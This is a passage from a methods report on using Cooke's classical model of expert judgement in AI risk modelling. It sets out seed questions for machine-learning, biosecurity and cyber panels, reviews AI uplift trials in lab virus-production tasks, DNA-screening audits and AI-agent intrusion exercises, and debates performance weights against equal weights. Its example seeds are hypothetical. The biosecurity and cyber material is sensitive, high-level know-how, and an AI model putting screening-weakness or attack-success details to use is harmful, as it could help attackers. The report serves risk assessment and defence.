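This question tests whether panelists know how far to trust a system card, which matters when a card supplies the evidence for a node. But OpenAI may not report the score, or Epoch AI may take too long to test the model. OpenAI's employees would know the company's own score and should skip the question. A large gap between the two scores could also come from differences in computing power or tools, so it would not show that OpenAI had exaggerated.

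**Price of an open model**

> On March 31, 2027, what will be the lowest price, in US dollars per million output tokens, that any developer lists for its own open-weight model with an overall score of at least 55 from Artificial Analysis?

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 55 in October 2026, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Kimi's developer promised open weights and listed a price of $10 per million tokens of output (tokens are the pieces of words that models read and write). A change in how Artificial Analysis calculates its scores would spoil a seed question about them unless the analyst specified the version. A model with a low price per token may also need many more tokens to finish a task, so the token price doesn't show what the task costs. A high overall score doesn't mean that a model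 has the dangerous capability in the target question.

**Reliability in real work**

> In November 2026, AI agents at this software company submitted 1,840 code changes for human review. What percentage did the reviewers accept without asking for a correction? The source is the company's unpublished review log.

The answer already exists, and panelists can't find it online. They need a description of the company's work and the models it used, or their estimates will depend mostly on guesses about the company. Its staff probably give agents the tasks that agents do well, and busy reviewers may accept poor work, so the percentage could overstate reliability. A panelist who allows for both effects will do better on this seed, and should also do better on target questions about how a model performs outside a test.

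## Seeds for biosecurity panelists

A biosecurity panel estimates what people do with an AI system's help and what happens afterwards. The risk model's nodes for this panel include how often untrained people complete laboratory work, how often screening stops a suspicious order, how often health agencies detect an outbreak early, and how large outbreaks become. Records of similar quantities often exist, but nearly all come from natural disease or lawful work.

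### Earlier panels on biology and health

The closest precedent is a panel on how people respond to different doses of biological agents that an attacker might use. Cooke records that Willy Aspinall ran it for Health Protection England. In results Colson and Cooke published in 2017, the equal-weight pool had a statistical accuracy of 0.41 and an information score of 0.24. Performance weights raised these to 0.68 and 0.61, so the combined score rose about fourfold.

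The advantage was smaller in cross-validation. With about 80% of the seeds used to set the weights, the performance-weighted pool's combined score was on average 2.0 times the equal-weight pool's. The ratio was about 1.3 with the smallest training sets and 2.4 with the largest. (Their table gives 0.453 for training sets of 60%, but this must be a misprint for 1.453, because only that figure produces the average at the end of the row.)

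Colson and Cooke report 12 experts and 12 seeds for this panel, while Cooke and colleagues list nine experts and ten seeds in 2019. Twelve seeds is almost certainly right. Colson and Cooke describe training sets of 1 to 11 seeds, which requires 12 in total. If the experts gave the usual three percentiles, no split of ten true answers over the four bins produces an accuracy of 0.41, but a split of 12 answers into 0, 7, 5 and 0 does. The 2019 entry is also identical to the one above it, for a panel on arsenic, so somebody may have copied the wrong row. Twelve experts is therefore also more likely, although we can't confirm this from the scores.

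Colson and Cooke chose this panel as their example of good performance on held-out seeds. Their example of poor performance, a panel on surgical procedures, also comes from health. The table shows both, with three other panels on related subjects. The last column gives the performance-weighted pool's combined score divided by the equal-weight pool's, again with 80% of the seeds used for training.

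| Panel | Experts | Seeds | Top-weighted expert's accuracy | Held-out ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection through blood and tissue | 14 | 15 | 0.83 | 3.0 |
| Biological agents | 12 | 12 | 0.31 | 2.0 |
| Terrorism | 7 | 10 | 0.02 | 1.3 |
| Spread of a deer disease to humans | 14 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.7 |
| Surgical procedures | 8 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.4 |

The two panels on how infections spread gave opposite results, so an analyst can't assume that performance weights will help just because they helped on a similar subject.

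Colson, Megiddo and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, took their seeds from the same kind of records as their targets. They interviewed experts from France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom by web conference in late 2016. The 30 targets were mostly future rates of antibiotic resistance, up to 2026, and the ten seeds came from two European surveillance systems. The interviewers warned the experts that the laboratories reporting to these systems could change from year to year, and asked them to allow for this in their ranges. The team invited nobody from industry, to avoid conflicts of interest.

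Each country's panel had only four to six experts. When Cooke and colleagues ranked 49 studies by their most accurate expert, the French panel came near the top and the Spanish panel came last, although the interviews followed the same design. A biosecurity panel of five could easily do as well as the French panel or as badly as the Spanish one.

### Trials of people with and without AI

Uplift trials measure something very close to a risk node. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading LLMs. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) and five of the 76 without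 (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome.

The trial had too few successes to rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% interval runs from a success rate about a quarter as high with LLMs as without them to one 2.6 times as high. People with LLMs did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.6.

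The result was much clearer for computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with LLMs were 4.2 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of problems. A seed about one kind of work is therefore a poor test of how well experts can estimate a node about the other.

Forecasters had predicted the laboratory result before it came out. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. These were the median forecasts for the share of participants who would complete the core tasks:

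| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Outcome | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups. None of the differences between groups that Parry and colleagues tested was significant at the 5% level, so the ranking of the groups is uncertain. Still, the virologists, who know the work best, seem to have overestimated beginners the most, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard it was to learn.

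Parry and colleagues also scored everyone's percentiles on 12 questions with known outcomes. The best 15 forecasters were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. These were effectively seed questions, but Parry and colleagues used the scores only to compare the best forecasters' views on epidemic risk with everyone else's. The questions would have been strongly dependent as seeds, because anyone who overestimated the novices would have been wrong on many of them at once.

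The groups were also small enough for chance to affect their success rates. If 6% of such people succeed in the long run, from one to eight of 77 may succeed, or about 1% to 10%.

New trials will be scarce. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The author proposes two such trials a year. The author also found the advance predictions very useful for interpreting the result. An analyst who wants seeds from the next trial should approach its organizers early and have the panel answer before anyone sees the data.

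The 2025 trial can still supply seeds, though only about older models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that wrong advice from the LLMs may explain part of the low success rate, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. They also checked how many people with LLMs had passed one planning step, and counted 33 under a stricter definition, compared with 56 originally, so a seed about that step would have had two defensible answers.

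### Surveillance, incident reports and audits

Surveillance agencies regularly publish new counts, which makes it easy to write seeds whose answers nobody knows yet. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes this kind of seed as ideal. The counts are the natural source of seeds for nodes about detection and outbreak size.

Forecasts from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic show how a panel's accuracy on such seeds can change within weeks. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed 41 infectious disease modelers over 13 weeks and gave them equal weights. In the first four surveys, the pool's median for reported cases at the end of the week was on average half the true number. In the other nine, the average error was 2.5%. All 13 of the pool's 90% ranges contained the outcome,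 but the ranges were wide, so this doesn't show that the individual modelers were well calibrated.

Four seeds from those first weeks would mostly have measured a single mistake about a new disease, and seeds from an ordinary winter would not have revealed that mistake. An analyst should therefore take surveillance seeds from several diseases and years, including at least one outbreak that surprised people. Each seed should use the number of *reported* cases, because estimates of total infections may change later.

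Laboratory incident reports are a suitable source of seed questions for nodes about accidents. The research organization GovAI notes in *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* that laboratory accidents are frequent but usually minor, while some forms of misuse are rarer but often more severe. A panelist could judge the frequency of small spills very well without knowing how often serious incidents happen. The number of reports also depends on how willing people are to report, so a rise may only mean that a laboratory has become more honest. The share of reports with a given outcome is therefore often a better seed than the total.

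Audits of DNA synthesis screening would test a safeguard directly. An auditor places test orders with suppliers and counts how many they stop. The result depends heavily on how hard the auditor tries to get past the screening, and suppliers that volunteer for an audit probably screen better than those that refuse.

Seed questions could also come from unpublished experiments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a test built from 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. The model estimates the probability that each experiment supports a hypothesis. An analyst could collect results from harmless experiments in the same way, but should ask panelists to estimate a quantity that the experimenters measured, because 21 yes-or-no questions are too few.

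### Why these seeds say little about deliberate misuse

Most of the target questions concern people who intend harm, and none of these sources has data on them. An attacker chooses the time and place of an outbreak, which are a matter of chance in a natural one. A supplier that stops 90% of an auditor's orders might stop a much smaller share of orders from a customer trying to avoid detection.

The uplift trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Its participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to hide their work. But they had only eight weeks, could not ask an expert, and may have had less motivation than an attacker. A panelist could therefore predict the trial's result exactly and still be far off about an attacker's chance of success.

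Recruiting specialists in malicious behavior may not solve the problem. On the terrorism panel in the table above, the expert with the highest combined score had a statistical accuracy of only 0.02. On the political violence panel that Calleo reanalyzed, every scored expert had a statistical accuracy below 0.001.

The analyst can at least ask for the two judgments separately. Panelists first estimate the rate under ordinary conditions, such as the share of novices who complete a laboratory task in a trial. Then they estimate how much higher or lower the rate would be for attackers. The seeds test only the first estimate, so if the panelists disagree mainly about the second, the seeds give little reason to favor any panelist. The number of people who attempt an attack should be a separate node, and good scores on laboratory seeds are no reason to give anyone more weight on it.

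### Seeds with sensitive answers

Some seed questions have answers that would help an attacker, such as how often a particular supplier's screening fails. The analyst should usually replace such a question with one about the average across many suppliers or about a harmless activity. Questions also need careful wording, because a very specific one can reveal that a weakness exists even if nobody publishes the answer.

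If several sensitive seeds are worth keeping, the analyst can score panelists without seeing the answers. Statistical accuracy depends only on how many true answers fall in each of a panelist's four bins, so the organization that holds the data can count them and return four totals per panelist. It should not return the bin for each question, because comparing panelists' bins can narrow down the answer. For example, an answer that falls between 20 and 40 in one panelist's bins and between 35 and 50 in another's must lie between 35 and 40. The method doesn't work for a single sensitive seed, because the totals reveal its bin. If the answers are percentages, the analyst can also calculate the information score without seeing them by fixing the background range at 0 to 100.

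The analyst can't remove one seed at a time or cross-validate with only the totals, so the data holder would have to run those checks as well. Secrecy also conflicts with Cooke and Goossens's requirement that outsiders be able to reproduce the result. A partial remedy is to deposit the answers with an independent reviewer before the panel meets, and to report the weights with and without the sensitive seeds.

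Panelists with access to confidential data may already know some of the answers and should skip those seeds. The panel's estimates can also be sensitive, because if the best-scoring experts all agree that a safeguard usually fails, that is useful to an attacker even if nobody has measured it. The analyst and the panel should agree beforehand on which results to publish and in how much detail.

### Four example seeds

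These illustrations are for a panel that meets on January 15, 2027. The organizations in them are hypothetical, and the answers are unpublished.

For a node about the size of outbreaks:

> Between January and June 2026, this health agency closed 240 investigations of disease outbreaks of any cause. In what percentage of them did it record more than 50 cases?

Like the target, this seed is about how often an outbreak grows large. But small outbreaks often go unnoticed, so the agency's files overstate the share of large ones. Many of the outbreaks may also come from a single source, such as a contaminated meal, and stop without any response. A panelist can know such outbreaks well and still be a poor judge of a disease that spreads from person to person.

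For a node about accidents:

> In 2026, staff and students reported 164 incidents in this university's biology laboratories. In what percentage of them did the safety office record that somebody needed medical treatment?

The answer is harmless and easy to check. It depends as much on the university's reporting habits as on its safety, so panelists need to know what the rules require people to report. The seed provides almost no information about rare, severe accidents, and even less about attacks.

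For a node about screening:

> In October 2026, auditors placed ten test orders with each of 20 DNA suppliers. The sequences were harmless, but the suppliers had agreed to treat them as restricted. What percentage of the 200 orders did the suppliers stop?

This seed closely matches the target, except that the suppliers volunteered and the auditors disguised nothing. Orders to the same supplier will often have the same result, so the 200 orders may give little more information than 20 would. A low percentage could be sensitive, so the auditors should do the counting and keep the answer and the suppliers' names to themselves.

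For a node about uplift:

> In a trial that ended in December 2026, 160 people with no laboratory experience attempted a first-year teaching exercise. Half could use the internet and an AI assistant, and the rest could use only the internet. How many percentage points higher was the completion rate with the assistant than without it? The answer can be negative.

Only this seed of the four tests how well panelists judge the difference that AI makes. Chance has a large effect on the answer. If about half of each group succeeds, a panelist who is sure that the assistant makes no difference should still give percentiles of about −13, 0 and 13. A teaching exercise is also short and well documented, so an assistant might help a great deal with it and very little with months of difficult work, or beginners might manage the exercise alone and need the assistant only for the harder work.

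## Seeds for cyber panelists

A cyber panel estimates how many attacks people attempt, how often those attacks pass each stage, how long defenders take to notice them, and how much a successful attack costs. Companies and governments count these things regularly, so the analyst has more answers to choose from than in machine learning or biosecurity. But nearly every count leaves out a large and changing part of what happened.

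Some stages may not need a panel. Murray and colleagues did not ask their experts about stages that attackers already pass at least 85% of the time. This kept the number of questions down, and AI could not raise those success rates by much.

### Earlier studies with the classical model

Teodor Sommestad, Hannes Holm, Mathias Ekstedt and others at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm applied the classical model to computer security in at least five studies between 2012 and 2014. *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks* (Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt, 2012) asked experts how often attackers succeed in running their own code on someone else's machine. Across 24 scenarios with different protections, the expected success rates were 15–67% for attacks on servers and 43–67% for attacks on users' programs.

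In two studies, experts estimated how long a professional tester needs to find an unknown flaw. The experts in *Effort Estimates for Vulnerability Discovery Projects* (Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt, 2012) thought a tester would have at least an even chance of finding a serious flaw within two weeks in any of 16 types of project. *Effort Estimates on Web Application Vulnerability Discovery* (Holm, Ekstedt and Sommestad, 2013) pooled the judgments of 21 experts. Their combined estimate was that a tester would need 7 hours to be 95% sure of finding a flaw if the developers had taken none of four precautions, and 53 hours if they had taken all four.

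The other two studies were about defenses. The 49 experts in *Estimates on the effectiveness of web application firewalls against targeted attacks* (2013) put the median share of attacks that a firewall stops at 25% under the worst conditions and 80% under the best. For *Quantifying the Effectiveness of Intrusion Detection Systems in Operation through Domain Experts* (2014), Sommestad, Holm and colleagues surveyed 165 people about 24 scenarios. Having any detection system mattered most, followed by tuning it to its environment.

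These numbers are out of date because they describe the software of that period and, in several cases, a human professional with a fixed amount of time, such as one week to prepare an attack on the firewall. But the design is still useful. Four conditions, each present or absent, give 16 scenarios, and an AI study could make the attacker's access to a particular model one of the four.

A survey of 165 people needs more seeds than a panel of ten, because more people have a chance to score well by luck. Suppose 100 respondents are so overconfident that their 90% ranges contain only 60% of the true answers, with the misses split evenly between high and low. The best possible calibration score on ten independent seeds requires counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1. Each of these respondents has a 1.7% chance of getting those counts, so the chance that at least one does is 81%. An accurate respondent's chance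 is only 2.6%. The lucky respondent will probably also have narrower ranges, and so a higher information score. Since an optimized cut-off often leaves only one or two people with weight, the lucky respondent could determine the result. With twenty seeds, the chance that one of the 100 gets the best possible calibration score falls to about 3%.

The wording of the seeds also matters. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) describes a system that estimates the probability of attacks on a company through its suppliers. It weights experts by their answers to general security questions, such as "Which was the number of new ransomware types over the last year?" The question doesn't name a source or define a type. One security company might count every variant separately while another groups hundreds together, so an expert who understands ransomware well could still miss the official answer.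 Even with a better definition, answers to this question would be weak evidence of whether an expert can judge the risk from a particular supplier.

### Whether experience or agreement can replace seeds

Analysts need seed questions because they can't assume that experienced or confident specialists give better ranges. Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2014), in *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance*, ran four surveys with 271 participants in total and found no significant correlation between calibration and either experience or self-rated knowledge. People who thought they knew more than others did tend to have more experience, so self-ratings carry some information about experience, but a risk model needs information about calibration.

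Agreement with the other experts predicted calibration better, with an average correlation of 0.41. If both measures follow a normal distribution, a person in the top half for agreement has about a 63% chance of being in the top half for calibration, which is far too weak a relationship to set weights. Agreement also can't reveal an error that most of the panel shares. This is a particular worry when AI is changing the field and everyone learned from the same past attacks.

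A cyber defense exercise gave the same group a chance to compare judgments with real events. *Expert Assessment on the Probability of Successful Remote Code Execution Attacks* (Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey of participants before the exercise, which 15 completed. They already knew the network, so the questions could omit much of the setting. Their average estimates of an attack's chance of success ranged from 43% to 86% over eight scenarios. They disagreed about twice as much when the attacker started without a user's access to the service. Each answer was a single percentage, and some said afterwards they would have preferred to give a distribution.

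In *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2012) then compared the estimates with attacks observed during the exercise. The experts were fairly inaccurate, but weighting them by expertise probably improved the predictions. The study covered only fifteen people in one exercise, so it can't show how large the improvement would be elsewhere. Its timing is still worth copying, because an analyst who gives a panel seed questions about an exercise just before it starts can have the true answers within days.

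### Sources of answers

Lists of software flaws grow fastest. According to Arctic Wolf's *The Continuing Risk of Remote Code Execution*, more than 48,000 vulnerabilities were published in 2025, over 20% more than in 2024. This count includes published flaws whether or not attackers used them, so more software, more researchers or better AI tools for finding flaws could each raise it without any increase in attacks. The company also reports that more than a third were rated "high" or "critical". A seed question about that share would have to specify whose ratings to use, because analysts often rate the same flaw differently.

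The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is closer to the panel's nodes. It lists a flaw only if there is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it and a clear way to fix it. The catalogue doesn't show how many attackers used a flaw or how often they succeeded. Listing a flaw also affects later exploitation, since defenders hurry to fix it, which gives attackers a reason to move on.

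*Incident statistics* depend on victims' willingness to report. If one victim in five reports an attack this year and one in four does next year, reports rise by 25% even if the number of attacks stays the same. Changes in reporting rules also affect the count. From December 2023, US securities rules required listed companies to disclose a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it was material. In May 2024, an official at the regulator encouraged companies to report other incidents under a different heading. After that, a seed question about the number of filings under the first heading would have tested whether panelists kept up with securities guidance.

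Attempts are the hardest node to find seeds for, because victims often don't notice a failed attack and rarely report one. Automatic alerts can't replace those reports, because in several published tests of detection systems, at least 96% of the alerts were false alarms.

Security companies' case files are more detailed, but their clients are not typical. Some call for help because their own defenses failed, and others because they can afford an investigation. The files also omit intrusions that nobody has noticed. If a seed question asks about detection times for intrusions that began in the last six months, the slowest detections will be missing and the typical time will look too short.

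*Insurers' claims data* are the natural source for seeds about losses. But the data include only customers the insurer agreed to cover, and those customers may not claim for losses below their deductible. Bills and lawsuits can arrive long after an attack, so a seed has to state the date on which the insurer reads the figure from its files.

The choice between a median and a mean matters because the two can differ widely. If 99 claims are for $50,000 each and one is for $20 million, the median is $50,000 but the mean is about $250,000. A model that multiplies the number of attacks by average harm needs the mean. A panelist may know the typical claim well but not know how often a huge one occurs. To test both, the analyst can use one seed about the median and another about the share of total losses that came from the largest 1% of claims.

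Controlled exercises with AI agents avoid underreporting, because the organizers see every attempt. In the final of the US government's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in software, and repaired 43. Organizers may have unpublished breakdowns that could serve as seeds, such as results by type of software. The seed has to specify how the organizers treat cheating, which made a large difference in the hacking tests that Kouremetis examined.

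### Frequent data and changing attackers

An analyst who convenes a cyber panel in January could have answers from all these sources by May. The timing of answers to machine learning seeds depends more on when developers release models and evaluators test them. In biosecurity, disease counts arrive quickly, but a laboratory trial of AI's effect can take more than a year.

Many of the cyber answers share a cause. One flaw in a widely used product can raise the number of exploited vulnerabilities, incident reports and insurance claims in the same month. Twelve monthly counts from one catalogue could therefore count as only a few independent seeds under the measure in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. Taking one or two seeds from each source is better.

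Panelists can do well on counts of frequent events by extending a trend, as they can with benchmark scores. *Borrowing Strength Across Vulnerabilities* (2026) tests statistical forecasts of how many sightings of particular vulnerabilities will be recorded, including how often the forecast intervals contain the outcome. An analyst could enter a simple model of this kind as an extra panelist with zero weight. If it scores as well as the best human on a group of seeds, those seeds probably test extrapolation more than knowledge of attackers.

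Extrapolation is least reliable when the attackers' abilities change. Holm and Sommestad (2017), in *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, made 1,223 attempts to break into machines with ready-made tools, exactly as a novice would have found them. Eight attempts succeeded (0.7%), all with the same tool. They concluded that attacks on servers were still too complicated for novices who can't adapt their attacks. The rates of 15–67% that experts gave in 2012 were not about novices, so they don't contradict this result, but even the lowest is more than 20 times as high.

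An AI system that supplied the missing skill could move novices from the lower rate toward the higher one, but how far is unknown. A panelist could know both rates exactly and still be wrong by a factor of ten about novices with AI. Seeds from ordinary incident files don't test that judgment. The files seldom show whether attackers used AI, so even the latest figures combine attackers who used it with those who didn't.

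Frequent data can at least show when panelists' knowledge is going out of date. The analyst could take five seeds from each of the last three half-years and look at the direction of the errors. If a panelist's medians are right and the seeds are independent, all five true values from the latest half-year will exceed them only about 3% of the time. If this happens for most of the panel, but only in the latest half-year, attackers may have changed faster than the panelists realized. Improved reporting could produce the same pattern, so the analyst should check for new reporting rules before attributing the errors to AI.

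### Five example seeds

The panel in these examples meets on January 15, 2027. The first two seeds use public sources, and the organizations in the other three are hypothetical.

The first seed is about how quickly attackers take up new flaws. The analyst reads the answer from CISA's catalogue on May 3, 2027.

> Of the vulnerabilities that CISA adds to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue between February 1 and April 30, 2027, what percentage will have an identifier that begins with CVE-2026 or CVE-2027?

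The percentage depends less on how many flaws CISA has time to process than a total would. But the year in an identifier is not always the year the flaw became public, and CISA may learn of an attack long after it happened. Chance also affects the answer, which could easily be 50% or 70% if CISA adds 60 flaws and the long-run share is 60%. Panelists can also calculate the share for earlier months, so the seed may reward those who do.

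The second concerns the number of attacks, and its answer should arrive in spring 2027, when the FBI usually publishes its annual report.

> By what percentage will the number of ransomware complaints in the FBI's Internet Crime Report for 2026 differ from the number in its report for 2025? Give a negative number for a fall.

This is easy to score but only loosely related to the node. It leaves out victims who don't report attacks and nearly all failed attempts. A panelist who expects more attacks but less reporting could correctly predict no change, and so could one who expects neither to change. The analyst should ask for reasons along with the percentiles, even though the reasons don't affect the score.

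For losses, an insurer supplies a figure from its unpublished claims file as of December 31, 2026.

> Between January and June 2026, this insurer opened 420 ransomware claims from businesses with fewer than 250 employees. What was the median loss per claim, in US dollars, before subtracting the part that the customer pays?

Panelists can't look up the answer, and its unit matches the target's. Some losses will still grow after December, and insured businesses may have better defenses than others because the insurer required them. The greatest weakness is that the median doesn't measure the rare, enormous losses that may dominate a risk estimate.

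Another hypothetical source, a company that investigates intrusions, provides the detection seed from its records of January 8, 2027.

> This company closed 180 investigations between July and December 2026. In what percentage of them did it record that the intruders had been in the network for more than ten days before anyone noticed?

Choosing cases by the date they closed includes some slow detections that a recent start date would exclude. But complicated cases take longer to close, so some may still be open and therefore excluded. Ransomware attackers reveal themselves when they demand payment, while spies try to stay hidden. Panelists therefore need to know the mix of cases, and a target question about spying would need its own seed question.

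The last seed is about an AI attacker. The organizers of an exercise will take the answer from their log on March 12, 2027.

> From March 1 to 5, an AI agent will make 20 attempts to break into each of ten closed test networks. The organizers have told the panel which model the agent uses and what counts as passing each of four stages. Of the attempts that pass the first stage without cheating, what percentage will also pass the second?

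This has the same conditional form as the nodes in an attack model. The 200 attempts provide as much information as a far smaller number of independent attempts, as with repeated test orders to one DNA supplier. If the agent rarely passes the first stage, the percentage will be based on only a few attempts. The test networks may also lack the alert staff and accidental obstacles of a real company. The agent faces no penalty if it is caught, so it tries again where a criminal who fears arrest might stop.

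## Choosing between performance weights and equal weights

After scoring the panelists, the analyst must decide whether to weight them by their scores or equally. Equal weights are simple, require no seed questions, and often work well because the errors of people with different backgrounds partly cancel. Performance weights are worth the extra work only if they improve the pooled distribution on questions that weren't used to set the weights.

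In the Great Lakes panel, the performance-weighted pool's combined score was about 14 times the equal-weight pool's on the 13 seed questions that set the weights. When Colson and Cooke set the weights on about 80% of those questions and tested both pools on the rest, the advantage shrank to 2%.

### Results on held-out seeds

Optimized weights outperformed equal weights in 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies when scored on the same seeds used to set the weights. Cross-validation is a fairer test. With ten seeds, the analyst computes weights from each of the 45 possible sets of eight, then scores the performance-weighted and equal-weight pools on the other two seeds. The *held-out ratio* is the performance-weighted pool's average combined score divided by the equal-weight pool's.

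This ratio was above 1 in 26 of the 33 studies. If neither kind of weight were better, chance would produce that many wins for performance weights less than once in a thousand times. Cooke and colleagues later counted 42 wins in 49 studies, which chance would produce about once in 5.5 million times. The 49 include the earlier studies, so performance weights must have done better in nearly all the newer ones. The ratio's geometric mean was 1.44 in the first analysis and 1.63 in the second.

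Cooke co-wrote both analyses of his own method, and he and Colson proposed the 80% rule in the same article that reported the 26 wins. Under an older measure, which averages over training sets of every size, performance weights won in 23 of the 33 studies, a result that chance would produce 1.8% of the time. The 80% rule is reasonable because weights from eight of ten seeds resemble weights from all ten, but the 2017 evidence is weaker without it.

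Performance weights score higher overall because their gain in information outweighs their loss in statistical accuracy. In the 49 studies, performance-weighted pools had an average accuracy of 0.43 on held-out seeds, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. In the earlier 33 studies, their information scores were about twice as high as those for equal weights. Combining 20% lower accuracy with twice the information gives a combined score about 1.6 times as high, close to the typical ratio.

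The loss of accuracy, which Cooke and colleagues call modest, looks more serious when converted into how often a pool's 90% ranges contain the truth. With ten seeds, the test set has only two, and a pool with exactly the right percentiles would average 0.56 on them. If a pool's medians are right, an average of 0.54 means that its 90% ranges contain the truth about 88% of the time, and an average of 0.43 means about 75%. The conversion is rough, because some studies had more seeds, but it suggests that performance-weighted pools are noticeably overconfident on new questions. This could be a problem for a risk model whose result depends on extreme values.

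The size of the advantage of performance weights over equal weights depended mainly on how accurate the panel's best expert was. The typical ratio was 2.1 when that expert's accuracy was above 0.5, and 1.2 otherwise. The number of experts made less difference.

As Cooke and colleagues acknowledge, a high ratio supports the weighting method but not any specific set of weights, including the one the analyst ends up using. They describe a 2018 panel on ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds, which gave 560 possible training sets of 13 seeds. Eight experts received weight on at least one training set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1. The test therefore compared equal weights with hundreds of different pools.

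### Whether the differences between experts are luck

If experts score differently only because of luck, there is no point in weighting them by their scores. Cooke and colleagues tested this possibility by scrambling the panels. For each seed, they dealt out the real experts' answers at random to imaginary experts, one each, so each imaginary expert ended up with a mixture of different people's answers. They then scored the imaginary experts, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies.

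If some experts are consistently good, scrambling spreads their answers over the whole panel and removes the highest scores. If the differences are luck, the real panel should look like any scrambled one, and its average accuracy should be above the 95th percentile of the scrambled panels in about 2.5 of the 49 studies. It was above that percentile in 20, far more than luck could plausibly explain.

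The result is strong evidence that experts differ, at least across the seeds in a study. The researchers roughly estimated that about ten of the 49 panels may still have had no real differences between experts. They found clearer differences in studies with more seeds.

An analyst can believe that some panelists are much better than others and still prefer equal weights, because ten seed questions may not show which ones are better. So evidence that panelists differ doesn't necessarily count against equal weighting. Cooke and colleagues argue that it does, because they think equal weighting assumes there are no differences.

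The test is also weaker when the answers to the seed questions share a cause. If ten benchmark questions all depend on one year's AI progress, a panelist who guessed that progress correctly by luck would score far better than any scrambled expert, whose answers mix optimism and pessimism. The test would count this luck as a persistent difference between panelists.

### The critics' objections

Clemen was the first to test the method on seeds that were not used to set the weights. He removed one seed at a time, recomputed the weights, and tested the pool on the missing seed. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, a result that would occur by chance about one time in five. Lin and Cheng applied the same test to more studies. According to Colson and Cooke, in 2008 they found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but a year later they found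 no significant difference across 40.

Cooke (2008) called out-of-sample performance the most important issue that Clemen had raised. In reply, he took 13 panels with at least 16 seed questions each, split each panel's seeds in half, and used each half to set weights that he tested on the other. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

Cooke also argues that tests that leave out one seed at a time are biased against performance weights. In his example, one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, and another says 20%. The analyst weights each expert by the probability their forecast gave the observed tosses. After five heads and five tails, the weights are equal, and the pool gives heads a 50% chance. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, so the pool gives heads a 68% chance and the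 missing tail only 32%. The reverse happens when the analyst leaves out a head. When each toss is left out in turn, the pool gives the ten observed results a combined probability only about 1% as high as under the original weights.

The arithmetic is right, but the reply is only partly convincing. The leave-one-out test looks worst when the tosses give five heads and five tails. Its average score over all possible results of ten fair coin tosses is exactly the average score that weights based on nine tosses would earn on a new toss. Those weights are poor because nine tosses can't split evenly, so one expert always gets at least four times the other's weight. Much of what Cooke calls bias is therefore a real loss of performance from learning weights from little data.

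His other replies are better. Removing a single seed can change an expert's accuracy by a factor of three or more, which makes leave-one-out results very noisy. Colson and Cooke also found large differences between the published scores and those of Lin and Cheng, who did not report checking their program against Excalibur. The most convincing answer to Clemen is the larger set of later results. Colson and Cooke combined their 33 studies with 40 that Eggstaff and colleagues had analyzed, and performance weights outperformed equal weights in 54 of the 73, even under the older and less favorable measure.

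Robert Winkler and colleagues also doubt the case for performance weights. Cooke and colleagues complain that such critics seem to accept no burden of proof. It seems fair to put the burden on those who favor performance weights, since these weights take more work and can leave some experts out of the result. The cross-validation results meet much of that burden for the method in general, but an analyst still has to justify using performance weights for each panel.

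### Success by the method's own score

All these comparisons use the combined score, which performance weights are designed to raise. Doubling the information score can make up for halving the accuracy score, and someone who cares mostly about avoiding surprises might not accept that trade-off.

Other measures do favor performance weights, though by less. In Eggstaff and colleagues' analysis, the truth was closer to the performance-weighted pool's median than to the equal-weight pool's in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions reused the seeds of only 62 studies, so they provide much less evidence than 75 million independent predictions would. Figures from Cooke and colleagues, who do not mention holding back any seeds for this comparison, imply that the equal-weight pool's median typically missed the truth by about 22% more than the performance-weighted pool's. A pool with an accurate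 median can still have inaccurate ranges.

In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo tested whole sets of percentiles with the *quantile score*, which is not part of the classical model. It penalizes each stated percentile by its distance from the truth, and more heavily when the truth falls on the side that the expert considered less likely. He simulated panels of eight experts who answered 20 seed questions and 40 new questions, and repeated each simulation 400 times. The table gives the error on the new questions as a fraction of the error with equal weights. The ranges cover seed questions with different degrees of dependence.

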